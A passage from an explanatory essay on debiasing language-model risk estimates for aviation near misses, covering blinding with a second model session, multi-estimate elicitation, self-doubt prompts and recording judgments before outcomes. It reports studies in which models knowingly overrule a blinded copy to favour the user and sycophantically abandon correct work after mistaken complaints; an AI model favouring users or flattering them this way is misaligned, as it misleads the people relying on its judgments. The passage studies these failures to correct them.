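The models were worse at arranging the blinding themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know them, they consulted a copy in only 8% to 35% of cases. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to the copy, but it left gendered pronouns in 18% or 33% of its requests, depending on the instruction. A model summarising a near miss could likewise leave in words such as "narrowly" and "fortunately".

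The models also didn't always accept the blinded copy's judgment. In a second experiment, they judged disputes between the user and someone else, and the copy didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor call this knowing favouritism. The exchange leaves a record of every case in which the model overruled its copy.

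One model session could extract the distance, timing, barriers and base rate from an incident report, and a second could estimate the risk from those alone. This should remove most of any closeness effect if the extraction is good. The method takes extra computing and time, and nobody appears to have tried it on near misses.

### What blinding throws away

The outcome of an incident is evidence about risk. In the example of 1,000 operations, an accident on the next operation should roughly double the estimate, but a model that was not given the outcome would leave it unchanged. Hiding the outcome makes sense when the model is judging whether the controller acted reasonably, but the model needs the outcome to estimate how dangerous the airspace is.

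The margin can also be evidence of risk. If blinding removed everything about closeness, the second session would treat a cable that nearly snapped like one with plenty of strength to spare. Blinding could also remove a controller's fright from a report that gives no distance, or a vivid but relevant detail such as the young man's trip to Nigeria.

An office could keep both estimates, one from the full report and one from the bare facts. If they differ, a person can check whether the text removed by the blinding contained evidence or only tone. The control with the informative distance shows whether the blinding removes too much. If it cuts a model's closeness effect from 0.74 to 0.05 but also cuts its response to the faulty display from 2.14 to 0.20, the blinding has introduced a worse error than the one it corrected.

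### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang similarly asked models for five estimates, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. One question was how likely a keen hiker and birdwatcher was to be a long-haul lorry driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated 2% when asked once. When asked for five estimates, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

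Averaging the five estimates may not help with a near miss. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, and all five estimates come from one session with the same alarming sentence in its context.

Only 11 of 45 preregistered tests, covering several biases and both ways of asking, showed a reliable effect. Just one effect clearly exceeded the size Jhang had set in advance as large enough to matter, and it was harmful. A model that has learned an outcome happened should give it a probability of 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one increased gpt-oss-120b's shortfall from 100% by 10.7 percentage points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points.

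Jhang then tested four other models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B, on problems with exact answers. In some, the model had to combine a base rate with new evidence. In others, it had to work out an overall success rate from figures the prompt gave as either successes or failures. The table shows the average error on the first kind and the gap between the two wordings on the second, both in percentage points.

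| What the prompt asked for | Error with base rates | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic in steps | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.16 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 4.04 |

Asking for more estimates reduced the effect of wording but increased the error on the base-rate problems, so a remedy can make a model more consistent but less accurate. Asking the model to weight its estimates added 2.75 points to that error, but whether the average then used or ignored the weights changed it by only about 0.05 points.

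On problems that arithmetic can solve, step-by-step arithmetic was by far the best method. It should help with a near miss if the report gives the number of flights, close passes and collisions. Most reports don't, so a model told to calculate anyway would have to make up the missing figures, and the alarming sentence might influence them.

### Asking the model to doubt itself

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, proposes asking a model "Could you be wrong?" after it answers. Psychologists have found that people judge better when they consider why they might be mistaken. In one demonstration, ChatGPT-4o was asked to assign words to the names Sara and John, and it gave "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "office" to John. Asked whether it could be wrong, it said that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. In another, it explained why too much choice makes people unhappy,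 and mentioned only after the same question that the effect often fails to replicate.

Hills ran each demonstration more than ten times with similar results, but didn't measure whether the question makes any estimate more accurate, and a model can name a bias without correcting it. The demonstrations also all start from flawed answers, so they can't show whether the question would lead a model to abandon a good one. For example, a model that had correctly given the same risk for both aircraft reports might change one of the estimates.

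General instructions to be careful have not reliably reduced bias. Bessis and colleagues tried three on their legal task, telling the models to act as a legal expert, to be meticulous, or to be ready to justify the verdict. Telling GPT-4o to be meticulous reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, leaving most of it in place. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify the verdict increased its order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. None of the three instructions removed the effect in either model, and no instruction that helped one model had a significant effect on the other. The prompts didn't ask for written reasoning, which might have worked better.

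### Judging the decision first

Another approach is to have the model record its judgment before it learns the outcome. Nakayashiki's note on judging decisions by what the agent knew beforehand came after the failure, and it removed only about a third of the errors. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) has an agent list its main claims, the checks behind them, and its confidence in each from 0 to 1 before it reads the user's reply. If the complaint is vague and the confidence is at least 0.5, the agent keeps its work and asks what failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it. The idea comes from research on outcome and hindsight bias, but the experiments used user complaints instead of outcomes.

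Bui tested five Gemini models and counted how often a mistaken complaint led them to break correct work. In one set of code reviews, this happened in 8.9% to 28.4% of cases without the list, and in at most 0.23% when the models wrote the list before reading the complaint. Writing the same list afterward gave very little of this benefit, so the timing seems to matter more than the content. Telling agents to be stubborn also protected correct work, but only by making them reject valid criticism too.

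The list helped stronger models less on harder material. On difficult academic questions, it cut mistaken reversals from 70.2% to 14.9% for the weakest model, but only from 7.5% to 6.2% for the strongest. In a set of 20 report reviews, the strongest model did slightly worse with it.

An incident system could work the same way. The model would first read what the controller knew, then record how reasonable the clearance was and how likely a conflict seemed. The system would then reveal that the aircraft had passed within 450 feet of each other. The model could change its verdict on the controller only if it named a fact that the controller should have known, but it could still freely revise its estimate of future risk.

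The comparison with complaints is loose, however, because a near miss contains information and a mistaken complaint does not. A model that kept its verdict in both cases would sometimes be wrong. Asking for an early verdict can also distort the later one, as it did with Bessis and colleagues' halfway ratings. Before relying on this method, an office should compare it with asking only once, using the same matched reports.
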